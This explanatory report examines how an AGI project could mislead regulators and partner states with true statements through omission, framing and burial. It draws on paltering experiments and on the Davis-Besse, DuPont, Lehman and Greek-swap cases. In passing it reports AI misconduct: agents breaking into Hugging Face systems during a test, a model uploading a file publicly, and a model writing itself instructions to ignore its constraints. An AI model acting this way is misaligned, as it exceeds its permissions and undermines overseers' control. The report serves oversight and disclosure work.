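# How an AGI project can mislead its overseers with true statements, and how they can detect it

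## Who oversees an AGI project, and how a true report can mislead them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human intellectual work. An AGI project is an organisation that builds AGI. It may be a private company, a national programme, or a body that several countries run together. The project answers to overseers, which are bodies with a right to information from it. These may be regulators, courts, the project's own governing board, or partner states, which are governments that fund, host or share control of the project but do not run it. Most overseers cannot examine the AI themselves, so they depend on what the project tells them. The project can mislead them even if everything it tells them is true.

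No multi-state AGI project exists as of October 2026. The nearest evidence comes from private AI companies, which vary widely in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, graded nine of them on information sharing. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D-. A company with a good grade tells outsiders more than its rivals do, but it may still leave out things that matter, since the graders cannot see most of what a company keeps back. Safety testing has a similar weakness. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on risk management in AI development, verifying that these systems are safe falls largely to the companies themselves, or to outside evaluators under contract to test the final product. An evaluator who tests only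 the final product learns little about the versions that staff were using months earlier.

### What each overseer needs to know

Nearly every overseer needs to know about four things:

- **Capabilities:** what the newest model can do, including under the conditions that suit it best.
- **Internal use:** what staff already do with models that the public has never seen, and what those models have access to.
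- **Incidents:** what went wrong or nearly did.
- **Plans:** what the project will train next, and who will get to use it.

Overseers differ in what they most need to know. A partner state cares most about capabilities and plans, because it has to decide whether to keep funding the project and judge whether another partner is about to gain an advantage. A regulator needs to know about incidents and internal use, with enough of the underlying data to judge whether the project's safety measures work. A board needs to hear about plans before it approves them, and about any time management set aside a safety procedure. A court usually gets involved late and has the narrower task of establishing who knew what, and when.

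*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers describe their security standards, staff screening, audits and review processes, including when those procedures did not work or the developer did not adopt them. Reporting these failures and gaps is the valuable part, because a developer can easily write a true description of its procedures on paper even if it does not follow them or they do not work.

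### Why the project knows more than its overseers

The project decides which tests to run and under what conditions, what to call the results, and when to send them. Its overseers see only the finished report and have to guess at those choices.

When a company sells access to a model, outsiders learn about it without the company's help, because customers complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors measure it. Outsiders lose these sources of information when only the company's own staff use the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and argue that it is also often the riskier kind of use. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs, none of which a public chatbot can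 do.

Internal deployment generates few outside signals, and they tend to come late. Employees leave and talk, data centres draw power, and in 2026 AI agents being tested internally reached other organisations' systems. Kwon and Casper go slightly too far when they write that internal deployment generates no outside signals.

Legislators have closed only part of the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which became law in 2025, require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The regulators get summaries without the evaluation data behind them, and neither law sets up a way to check one against the other. Both laws also call for a risk review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither defines the word. In the European Union a developer owes a detailed report on a model when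 it places that model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper say, regulators mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. (They also point to a recital under which building a model into an in-house system may count as placing it on the market, so the European position is unsettled.)

A developer also has some say over when it must report again. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, adding tools and new tasks as it goes. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company owes no new disclosure if its own criteria class each small change as immaterial. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the learned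 numbers that make up a model), but officials could only demand the weights of models they know about. Overseers in other industries get information earlier. US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing starts.

### Three ways to mislead with one test report

Suppose a project tests a new model on 120 computer-intrusion tasks and must report the results to a partner state. In the first run, the model has one attempt at each task and no special tools, and it solves 31 tasks (26%). In the second run, it has ten attempts at each task and a full set of hacking tools, and it solves 78 (65%). A real attacker would work under conditions like those in the second run. The project does not want to worry the partner state or lie to it, and it has three ways to avoid both.

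**Omission** is leaving out a fact the overseer needs. The project reports the first run accurately but does not mention the second. The partner state reads "31 of 120" and concludes that the model is a weak hacker.

**Framing** is presenting true facts through definitions, categories or comparisons that lead to a false conclusion. Here the project reports both runs. But it defines "autonomous capability" as solving tasks at the first attempt without tools, states that the model falls well below its threshold for this, and labels the second run "assisted performance". It adds that the model did worse than human experts. The experts were a team of five who had a week for each task.

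**Burial** is disclosing the important fact in a form, in a place or among a quantity of material that keeps the overseer from noticing it. For example, the project sends a four-page summary of the first run with a 900-page annex. The second run is on page 612, in a row labelled "configuration C". If anyone complains later, the project can truthfully say that it disclosed the result.

### Lying and paltering

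Deliberately misleading someone with true statements is paltering rather than lying in the ordinary sense. *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) breaks a lie into three parts: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener ends up with a false belief. A palter has the intent and the false belief but no literally false words, while a false statement made without the intent is an honest mistake. Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, gives the example that he could truthfully say he reached the finals of a recent world pairs championship. He would be leaving out that about a tenth of all pairs reach the finals and that his results are usually worse. In written reports, palters are usually half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Modern civil law on deceit covers many of these.

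Schauer and Zeckhauser conjecture that paltering may do more harm in total than lying, because people do it more, as it is safer and easier. A palterer who gets caught can fall back on the exact wording and claim that the listener misunderstood, whereas a lie contains a false sentence that someone can point to. There are also many ways to palter about a fact but only a few ways to lie about it, and most people feel less discomfort paltering than lying.

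*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested parts of this. It distinguished paltering from lying outright and from lying by omission, which means staying silent about someone's mistaken belief. A palter can answer a direct question, while silence works only until someone asks. The distinction matters less in written reports than in conversation. A report that leaves out a second run still states the result of the first, so an omission from a report usually works as a palter.

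In one experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half the participants chose between the truth and a lie ("This car has never had problems"). The others chose between the truth and a palter, the true but misleading statement that the car drove smoothly and had started in extreme cold the week before. A sale earned a one-dollar bonus, and its chance was 30% with the truth, 80% with the lie and 60% with the palter. Although the palter was less likely to produce a sale than the lie, 71% of those offered the palter chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie.

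A face-to-face experiment tested how paltering affects the other party in a negotiation. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial building than for housing, and the buyer planned to build commercially. When the student asked about the plan, the buyer admitted it, lied about it, or paltered by saying that the firm had only ever developed residential property.

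| What the sellers believed and accepted | Buyer told the truth | Buyer paltered | Buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the buyer would build commercially | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Lowest price they would accept | $53.6m | $46.5m | $45.2m |
| Trust in the buyer before learning the truth (1–7) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Buyer's honesty after learning the truth (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant in any row. The differences in trust before the students learned the truth were not significant either, which is discouraging for an overseer because the sellers who had been fooled did not realize it.

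Palterers also rate their own honesty higher than the people they mislead do. In an online version with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. Of the buyers told to be honest, 20% paltered anyway. A project's staff may sincerely believe they have been honest with a partner state that will feel cheated when it learns the rest. Direct questions seem to make people judge their own paltering a little more harshly. In a last experiment, with 255 people, participants rated their own palter as less ethical when it answered a question about the engine than when nobody had asked.

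Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, of whom 52% said that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% that they told outright lies. This survey deserves less weight than the experiments because of co-author Francesca Gino's apparent role in it. *Living #49*, from Many Co-Authors, a project that reviews the origin of the data in her papers, reports that three of her four co-authors said she helped collect the survey data but not the data for the experiments. The fourth, Zeckhauser, said he did not know. The experiments involved strangers and small sums, and a regulator's technical staff will read a test report more carefully than a student reads about a land sale, but they do show that a true answer can mislead about as well as a false one.

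An overseer who rejects every suspicious report would also reject some honest ones. Schauer and Zeckhauser work through an example in which 5 of every 100 messages are palters. A reader who believes every message makes 5 mistakes. A reader who rejects everything suspicious catches all 5 palters but, if that also means rejecting a tenth of the honest messages, makes 9.5 mistakes. When 10 messages in 100 are palters, the first reader makes 10 mistakes and the second makes 9. These totals count both kinds of mistake equally, but for an AGI project, believing a reassuring account of a dangerous model could do vastly more harm than asking an unnecessary follow-up question.

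### Control over what anyone finds out

The experiments cover one speaker answering one question. An organisation can intervene much earlier. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four kinds of practice by which a firm can keep evidence of risk from doing its work:

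- **Information generation:** influencing what research people do, and how.
- **Information visibility:** controlling what circulates inside the firm and what leaves it.
- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how others interpret the evidence and how far they trust it.
- **Information acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk.

Omission and burial both belong under visibility. In the invented case, the project either leaves out the result of 78 tasks or puts it on page 612. Framing mostly belongs under perceived credibility, because the partner state has the number but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

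Generation and acknowledgment are harder for an overseer to deal with, because the project may have no finding to hide. A project that expects a bad result from the second run can decide not to do it. Its report is then complete, but the partner state is no better informed. Or the staff can discuss the 78 solved tasks in a meeting and never write down that the model has passed the project's own danger threshold. If the regulator then asks for every finding that a model has passed the threshold, the project can truthfully answer that it has none. A duty to report what the project knows does little to stop it from avoiding such findings. Of Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of policy options, mandatory experimentation addresses this problem most directly.

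### Secrets a project may keep

Some secrecy is legitimate. Step-by-step accounts of how a model broke into a network, or could help make a pathogen, would help attackers. Details of how the project protects its model weights would help a thief. Kwon and Casper accept that models and the methods of building and evaluating them are real trade secrets, but they note that other high-stakes industries let regulators verify claims without making such secrets public.

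Most proposals would give different information to different recipients. Participants in a 2026 workshop, reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), supported sharing the general findings of risk models widely but giving detailed scenarios and parameters only to trusted technical bodies. They also warned that developers have good reason to say nothing if the law doesn't protect them when they disclose early. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* would send information about development and deployment only to governments, but would share information about risks and mitigations with governments, other developers and independent experts.

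Where states do not trust one another, the arrangements become more elaborate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a proposal for checking compliance with future treaties, suggests that a developer could load its training code and its records of computing use onto one computer. A representative of the developer would watch to make sure the inspectors used the computer only for the agreed purpose. Employees could answer inspectors' questions but disclose only a very small amount of information.

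These arrangements differ from concealment because the overseer knows that something is missing. In declared withholding, the project says that it is keeping something back, and why. In the invented case, the project could report both runs and add that it has removed the transcripts of the 78 successful intrusions because they would help attackers, and that the regulator's cleared staff can read them on site. The partner state then knows how capable the model is and who can check the transcripts.

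A declaration can also mislead. Suppose the project announces that it is withholding "the annex on assisted testing, for security reasons", and that annex contains the only mention of the second run. The statement is true, and some of the annex is sensitive. But an attacker would learn nothing useful from the score of 78 out of 120, so security is no reason to keep it from the partner state.

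## Spotting omission: facts left out of the report

Overseers usually learn of an omission years later, when an accident or a lawsuit reveals the missing fact. In two American cases, one at a nuclear plant and one at a chemical company, there are enough documents to trace the omission within the organization.

### The inspections at Davis-Besse

The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company ran the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. The reactor sits in a steel vessel with a domed lid, called the head. 69 nozzles pass through the head to let operators move the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes steel if it leaks. A metal structure surrounds the nozzles, so staff could inspect them only by pushing a small camera through openings around the structure's base.

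In 2001 operators of several similar plants found cracks running around their nozzles. If such a crack grows far enough, the nozzle can shoot out of the head, leaving a hole through which coolant escapes. On 3 August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sent operators Bulletin 2001-01. The NRC asked how susceptible each plant was to this cracking, what inspections staff had carried out in the past four years, and what they planned next. It also asked operators to describe "any limitations (insulation or other impediments) to accessibility of the bare metal". An operator that did not plan to inspect by 31 December had to justify running the plant after that date.

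FirstEnergy had planned its next shutdown for the end of March 2002. Staff estimated that a shutdown starting in January would last 45 days instead of 34 and cost more, mostly for replacement power. The company therefore had a financial reason to argue that its past inspections were good enough. The estimates come from the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), in which FirstEnergy admitted the facts of the case.

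Cook (2001) circulated a draft of the first reply to the NRC to colleagues on 23 August. The draft answers only half of the NRC's question about limitations. It explains that the insulation sits about two inches above the head and does not get in the way. It mentions the surrounding structure and its 18 openings, but not that the structure made some nozzles hard to inspect, which some employees knew. It says the inspections covered "the entire head (bare metal) area accessible through the weep holes" (the openings), and a hurried reader could easily miss the word "accessible".

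One comment on the draft proposed promising an extra test for any nozzle that staff could not fully see. The reply was "I left this out for the reasons of my previous e-mail". The omission doesn't prove concealment, since a similar promise remained elsewhere in the draft. But that promise mentioned hidden areas only as a possibility, when staff already knew that the structure obstructed their view.

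Between September and November FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters, which federal rules required to be complete as well as accurate. By then the company was not only leaving facts out but also making false statements, which appeared in four of the letters.

| Letter | What FirstEnergy told the NRC | What its staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2731 | Staff inspected the head according to the plant's boric acid procedure | The engineer who inspected it in 1996 had noted that staff could not fully carry out the procedure |
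| 2735 | Staff inspected the entire head in 1996 | The same engineer's video showed that the openings made this impossible |
| 2741 | Staff cleaned the head in 2000 to allow a good inspection in 2002 | Substantial boric acid deposits remained |
| 2745 | The 1996 inspection covered every nozzle except four in the centre | The 1996 video contradicted this too |

The last letter also contained a calculation that the risk of damage to the reactor core was acceptably low. The calculation relied partly on the 1996 inspection, and the engineer who had carried out that inspection assured the calculation's author that the description of it was correct. The NRC therefore received a reassuring number that depended on the fact FirstEnergy had left out.

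The letters persuaded the NRC, which let the plant run until 15 February 2002, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). On 7 March workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the head, where leaking coolant had eaten away the steel. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that 6.35 mm of stainless steel remained where 165 mm of carbon steel should have covered it. The audit office of the US Congress, GAO, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in its report *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

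The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest fine it had imposed up to then. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations. The NRC (2006) described the central failure as incomplete information.

The NRC itself had some of the missing information. During the 2000 shutdown, its resident inspector had seen a picture of rust and boric acid on the head, which GAO later reproduced. Anyone who compared the picture with the letter about the cleaning would have had reason to ask questions. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The commissioners rejected most of the Inspector General's findings as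 unjustified, in a reply by their chairman, Meserve (2003).

### What DuPont did not report about PFOA

The chemical company DuPont began using PFOA, a synthetic compound, to make Teflon products in West Virginia in 1951. Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. It must do so without being asked, so it has to recognise the risk itself.

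In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. By 1987 it also knew that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline of one part per billion. It reported neither finding. According to the EPA's memorandum on the settlement, the agency learned of both in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over the water, sent in documents he had obtained through the lawsuit.

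The EPA had even requested "known toxicological information" about PFOA in May 1997, under the plant's waste permit. DuPont sent some a month later but left out the 1981 data. The partial answer probably hid the omission better than a refusal, which would have alerted the EPA that something was missing.

DuPont argued that it had already submitted similar data from laboratory animals, so the human data only confirmed those results and was not conclusive evidence of substantial risk. The EPA replied that it had never had human data on this and considered the finding highly significant. A DuPont spokesperson said that the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). By arguing that the evidence was not conclusive, DuPont replaced the legal test with a stricter one. Information can reasonably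 support a conclusion long before it is conclusive, so a company that waits for conclusive evidence may wait for decades.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The penalty was the largest administrative one the EPA had ever obtained, but the theoretical maximum for the 1981 data alone was $183.8 million. Even with all the documents available, the two sides disputed how much the omission mattered. One reason the EPA settled for less was that a judge might have found that the omission had not directly disrupted the agency's work, which would have cut that maximum to about $6.1 million.

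### The discloser applies the materiality test

A fact is material if it is important enough that it must be reported. In both cases the company decided whether a fact was material before the overseer knew the fact existed. If the company decided it was immaterial, the overseer saw neither the fact nor the decision, so it had nothing to dispute.

A company can leave out important findings without acting in bad faith. Its staff know the product, usually believe it is safe, and see findings one at a time, so each looks like another small result similar to an earlier one. They also know what they could lose by reporting a finding. The overseer may have other evidence that would change the finding's meaning, but it can't combine the two if the finding is left out.

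The EPA said that after it filed its first complaint against DuPont in July 2004, industry sent in significantly more substantial-risk reports, as well as useful information that fell below the legal threshold. The EPA gave no figures and had an interest in showing that its penalty deterred others. If it was right, though, companies had been deciding what met the threshold partly by the penalty they expected for not reporting, since the wording of the law had not changed.

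Taking the judgement away from companies altogether would create a different problem, because important documents could be buried among the rest. During the settlement talks, DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of material on PFOA. The agency already had most of it, but three of the studies should have been reported years earlier. Somebody has to filter the material, and the company's staff are often the only people who can do it quickly.

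### What AI developers report about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines disclosure rules for AI models that developers use on their own research, code and infrastructure. It finds that the rules mostly let developers choose which facts to report. SB 53 does not specify which facts about internal use belong in its quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a developer has used a model, including to build or test other models, but doesn't specify which facts to include either.

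Developers volunteer some facts. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and disclosed that staff had used the model widely in the later stages of its development. It also described a 24-hour period of safety testing before wide internal use. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. These disclosures are useful, but each company chose what to disclose, so an overseer cannot tell whether a missing fact is unfavourable or nobody thought to include it.

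Charnock and colleagues propose a common list covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They would give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do internal models differ in capability from public ones?
- What safety measures apply to internal models?
- What share of the changes to the training process for its most advanced models does a human expert review, and how?

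The last question is the hardest to answer selectively because the answer must be a proportion. A developer can truthfully write that "experts review changes to the training process" even if they review only one change in twenty.

Their paper accepts that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because published safety frameworks create a record that regulators can later hold against them. The DuPont case gives reason to doubt this. DuPont also had a written record, but it was in the company's own files, and it took a lawsuit to get the 1981 data out. A published framework helps a regulator only if someone can compare it with what the company did.

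### OpenAI's rules for publishing misbehaviour

OpenAI stated its materiality test on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company defines misalignment as behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

Any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether public disclosure is appropriate. The first three are questions of fact, but the framework leaves disclosure to judgement, with a stated preference for transparency when a case's significance is uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, employees report to senior safety and alignment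 leaders, who decide whether a case needs further investigation.

OpenAI puts each case on one of three tracks. It aims to publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go onto a slower track with no fixed deadline. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company may issue an early notice, that legal and security obligations can delay the details, and that employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can raise it with senior leadership.

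There is a good case for letting the company decide. Its staff see the behaviour first and understand it best, and an outsider often wouldn't know what to ask about. The definition is also broad. SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, while OpenAI's first six reports include one about a model that uploaded a file to a public website so it could cite the file as a source. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no explicit disclosure standards and that the company hopes its voluntary step will inform shared ones.

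The main objection is that OpenAI makes every decision internally, including on appeals. Nobody outside learns how many cases employees flagged or how many the teams decided not to publish. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, which implies that the current ones leave a lot to judgment.

The framework also sets its loosest deadlines for the most serious incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported that this incident would have gone onto the slow track. A complicated break-in takes longer to investigate than a stray upload, but the people affected need to know about it sooner, and the framework does not guarantee them early notice.

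An overseer can combine the two positions by letting OpenAI decide what the public sees and requiring a confidential list of every flagged case with the decision on each. The company's staff would still filter the cases, but a regulator could check their decisions.

### Four forms of omission, and how to look for each

Omissions take four forms. They leave different signs in a report and call for different first checks.

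**The project may have no measurement to report** because nobody looked, or nobody could. In the draft reply to the NRC, FirstEnergy wrote that the plant "has not previously identified" leaks or cracks in its nozzles. That may have been true, but the staff had not been able to see all the nozzles. Overseers can look for reports that claim something is absent without saying how hard anyone searched for it.

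The overseer should first ask how much the search covered and what limited it. If an AI project reports no attempts by its agents to evade monitoring, the overseer should ask what share of the agents' sessions was monitored, and whether the monitoring caught evasions that testers had staged. The overseer should also ask why a test in the last report is missing from this one, although the reason may be innocent, such as the test having become too easy to be informative. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish can discourage developers from examining themselves closely. A stricter duty to report may therefore produce more of this kind of omission.

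**The project may have measured something and judged it immaterial.** DuPont's placenta data is the clearest example. One sign is a denial with an undefined qualifier, such as "no significant incidents" or "no material change in capability". Another is a few examples without the total number of cases. OpenAI's reports mention 27 summaries in which one unreleased model had added instructions to itself, including some to ignore its constraints, but the company warns that the reports do not indicate how often misalignment occurs.

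The overseer should first ask for a list of the results the project considered and left out, with the reason for each and who made the decision. It should then pick a few entries at random and read the underlying records. A general request for everything relevant, like the one the EPA made in 1997, is not enough.

**Reported for one period or model only.** The report is complete for the models and dates it covers but leaves out problems with others. At Davis-Besse, the regulator set the period itself. The NRC asked about the past four years, so the draft reply described the 1998 and 2000 inspections. The 1996 inspection fell just outside that period. An engineer had recorded after that inspection that staff could not fully carry out the procedure, but FirstEnergy cited it in later letters as evidence that staff had seen the whole head.

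The sign of an omission is a conclusion broader than its evidence, such as a statement about "our systems" that rests on tests of one model. To check, the overseer can draw a grid with the project's models down one side and the months across the top, mark what each report covers, and ask about the empty squares, starting with the models that staff used most. Reports that developers publish only when they release a model will leave many squares empty, since they can miss continuing internal work that did not contribute to that model. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The grid also shows a gap in OpenAI's first six reports. All six involve unreleased models or training runs, according to *“Not solved”* (Constantin, 2026), so they don't show what the company has seen in the models it sells.

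The project may **postpone** reporting a fact that it intends to disclose later. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited to combine several cases or include them in the document accompanying a new model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The signs are phrases such as "under investigation" with no date, and events much older than the report describing them. OpenAI presented its six reports as behaviour observed in the last six months, but the earliest incident dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI may have discovered it late, but overseers can't tell without the date of discovery.

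The first check is therefore to ask when an employee first knew about each incident. Even a short delay can matter. By early August 2004, weeks after the EPA had filed its complaint about the earlier omissions, DuPont had received blood tests showing high PFOA levels in twelve people living near its plant. The EPA got the results on 15 September, again from Bilott. A partner state should compare when staff first knew about each incident with the dates of its own decisions, and look hardest at any incident that staff knew about before a funding vote but the project reported after it.

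## Spotting framing: true facts arranged to mislead

A report's framing can mislead even when every section is filled in. The figures are correct under the writer's definitions, but readers assume different definitions and draw the wrong conclusions. The best-documented example comes from banking, where an investigator recovered both the published figure and the one staff had calculated privately.

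### How Lehman Brothers booked loans as sales

Lehman Brothers was an American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. During its last year, investors and credit-rating agencies paid close attention to its leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its own capital. At a leverage of 20, a 5% fall in asset values wipes out the bank's capital. By January 2008 Lehman's chief executive had ordered staff to halve the bank's holdings of property and risky loans, but many of these could be sold only at a large loss. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), the official investigation in the bankruptcy case, explained how Lehman lowered its leverage in another way.

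Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to take them back on a set date by repaying the cash plus interest. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it must repay appears as a debt. In an ordinary repo, the securities are worth about 2% more than the cash. In Lehman's Repo 105, they were worth at least 5% more, or $105 for every $100 received. Lehman argued that it had given up control of the securities because $100 would not buy back $105 of them, and that the deal was therefore a sale under a US accounting standard, SFAS 140.

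Lehman used these deals around the end of each quarter, when it had to publish its accounts:

1. Shortly before the quarter ended, it handed over the securities, usually for seven to ten days, and recorded a sale.
2. It used the cash to pay off other short-term debts, so both its assets and its debts fell.
3. A few days into the new quarter it borrowed money elsewhere, repaid the cash with interest, and put the securities back on its balance sheet.

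Lehman published its net leverage, the ratio of its net assets to its tangible equity, a measure of capital. Net assets exclude some assets, such as securities Lehman held as collateral for loans to others. On 31 May 2008 it had $327.8 billion in net assets and $27.2 billion in tangible equity, so it reported net leverage of 12.1. Repo 105 had taken $50.4 billion off the balance sheet. Adding that back gives (327.8 + 50.4) ÷ 27.2, or 13.9.

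| Quarter ending | Net assets reported | Removed by Repo 105 | Tangible equity | Net leverage reported | Net leverage with the loans counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $373.0bn | $38.6bn | $23.1bn | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $396.7bn | $49.1bn | $25.7bn | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $327.8bn | $50.4bn | $27.2bn | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Repo 105 changed Lehman's net leverage by 1.7 to 1.9, while Lehman's own threshold for reopening its closed accounts was a change of 0.1.

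Comparing each report with the last would not have exposed the practice, because reported leverage fell by 4.0 points between November and May, and leverage including the loans fell by 3.9. Lehman was reducing its leverage, but it was always more indebted than it appeared.

The daily figures reveal much more. The Repo 105 balance was $31.0 billion on 22 February 2008, $40.0 billion on 28 February and $49.1 billion on 29 February, when the quarter ended. Two weeks later it was $12.8 billion. Managers had a guideline to limit these spikes by capping the month-end balance at 120% of the daily average, but staff regularly broke it.

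Another sign was that Repo 105 cost Lehman more than an ordinary repo, which it could have done with the same securities and mostly the same lenders. Former employees told Valukas that the purpose of Repo 105 was to shrink the balance sheet. Lehman also couldn't find an American law firm to support treating the deals as sales, so it relied on an opinion under English law from a London firm, and its American units sent their securities to the London subsidiary.

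Outsiders asked how leverage was falling. On calls with analysts, Lehman's finance chief, Erin Callan, described sales of illiquid assets and did not mention Repo 105. A Lehman employee had written in December 2007 that without Repo 105, leverage would be about 18.0 rather than 16.3. The rating agencies, the regulators and Lehman's directors told Valukas that they had not known about the practice and would have wanted to know.

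Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140, because he thought Lehman's reports could be misleading either way. He also found a plainly false statement in the notes to the accounts, which claimed that Lehman treated all its repos as loans. The case is therefore not pure framing, but the leverage ratio would have misled readers even without the false note.

### Greece's currency swaps

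Greece's dealings with Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, are closer to the position of a partner state. EU governments must report their deficits and debts to Eurostat twice a year. In December 2000 and June 2001, Greece made deals with the bank Goldman Sachs that reduced its reported debt.

Greece had borrowed partly in dollars and yen. A currency swap lets a government exchange such a debt for one in euros, normally at the market exchange rate. In an off-market swap, the two sides agree on a different rate. Suppose a government owes $10 billion, worth €11 billion at the market rate, and a bank agrees to a swap that values the debt at €9.5 billion. The government reports a debt of €9.5 billion, but it also has to pay the bank the other €1.5 billion over the following years through the terms of the swap. It has in effect taken out a loan that does not appear in its debt figures.

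According to Goldman Sachs, the real deals used a historical exchange rate and cut Greece's reported debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3% to 103.7% of its annual output. *Revealed*, an investigation by the finance magazine Risk, put the total charge to Greece at about $200 million. Part of this covered the risk that Greece would not pay, which lenders charge for.

Goldman Sachs and the Greek government maintained that the swaps were consistent with Eurostat's principles at the time. *Eurostat rules described 'Greek-type' swap*, another Risk article, partly supports them, finding that the deal resembled a blueprint in Eurostat's 2002 accounting guide. *Falsification of Greek public finance data*, an article on the commentary site Market Oracle, argues that Eurostat's later account contradicts the claim that the swaps were legal. If Goldman Sachs is right, Greece misled Eurostat while following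 its rules.

Accounts also differ on when Eurostat found out. Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps* reports that the office said it learned of the swaps in early 2010 and settled how to count them that September. But the magazine *Risk* had described them in 2003, and a Goldman official testified that Eurostat knew about them. As with the photograph of the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse, the overseer may have had the evidence but not compared it with the report.

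The swaps were a small part of the problem with Greek statistics. Greece also misreported its deficit, which is different from framing true facts to mislead. It sent Eurostat two different sets of figures on 2 and 21 October 2009, and the second raised the 2008 deficit above the 5.0% of output it had previously reported, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)1* (2010).

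EU governments responded in 2010 with Regulation 679/2010, which lets Eurostat officials check the government accounts behind a country's figures when they find serious problems. Eurostat also asks every government to declare any off-market swaps each time it reports, a spokesman told IBTimes UK. Asking about swaps directly makes that trick harder to repeat, because a government would have to lie, but access to the accounts is more useful against tricks nobody has thought of yet.

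### Words with a private meaning

Lehman and Greece relied on public accounting rules that an expert could look up. An organisation can also give an everyday word a special meaning in its internal rules, and outsiders may not realise that the word is being used differently.

The US Defense Department did this with the word "collect". A 1982 regulation counted information as collected by its intelligence agencies "only when it has been received for use by an employee", and electronic data only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. In *When Is Intelligence Considered "Collected"?*, Aftergood (2006) pointed out that intercepting a phone call therefore did not count as collecting it. The Intercept (2014) published a handbook for intelligence staff that contrasted this definition with the Army's dictionary, in which collection means gathering information.

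Suppose an agency intercepts and stores a million calls, and analysts receive 200 of them. The agency could truthfully tell an oversight committee that it collected 200 calls. The number is exact, so the committee has little reason to ask what it leaves out.

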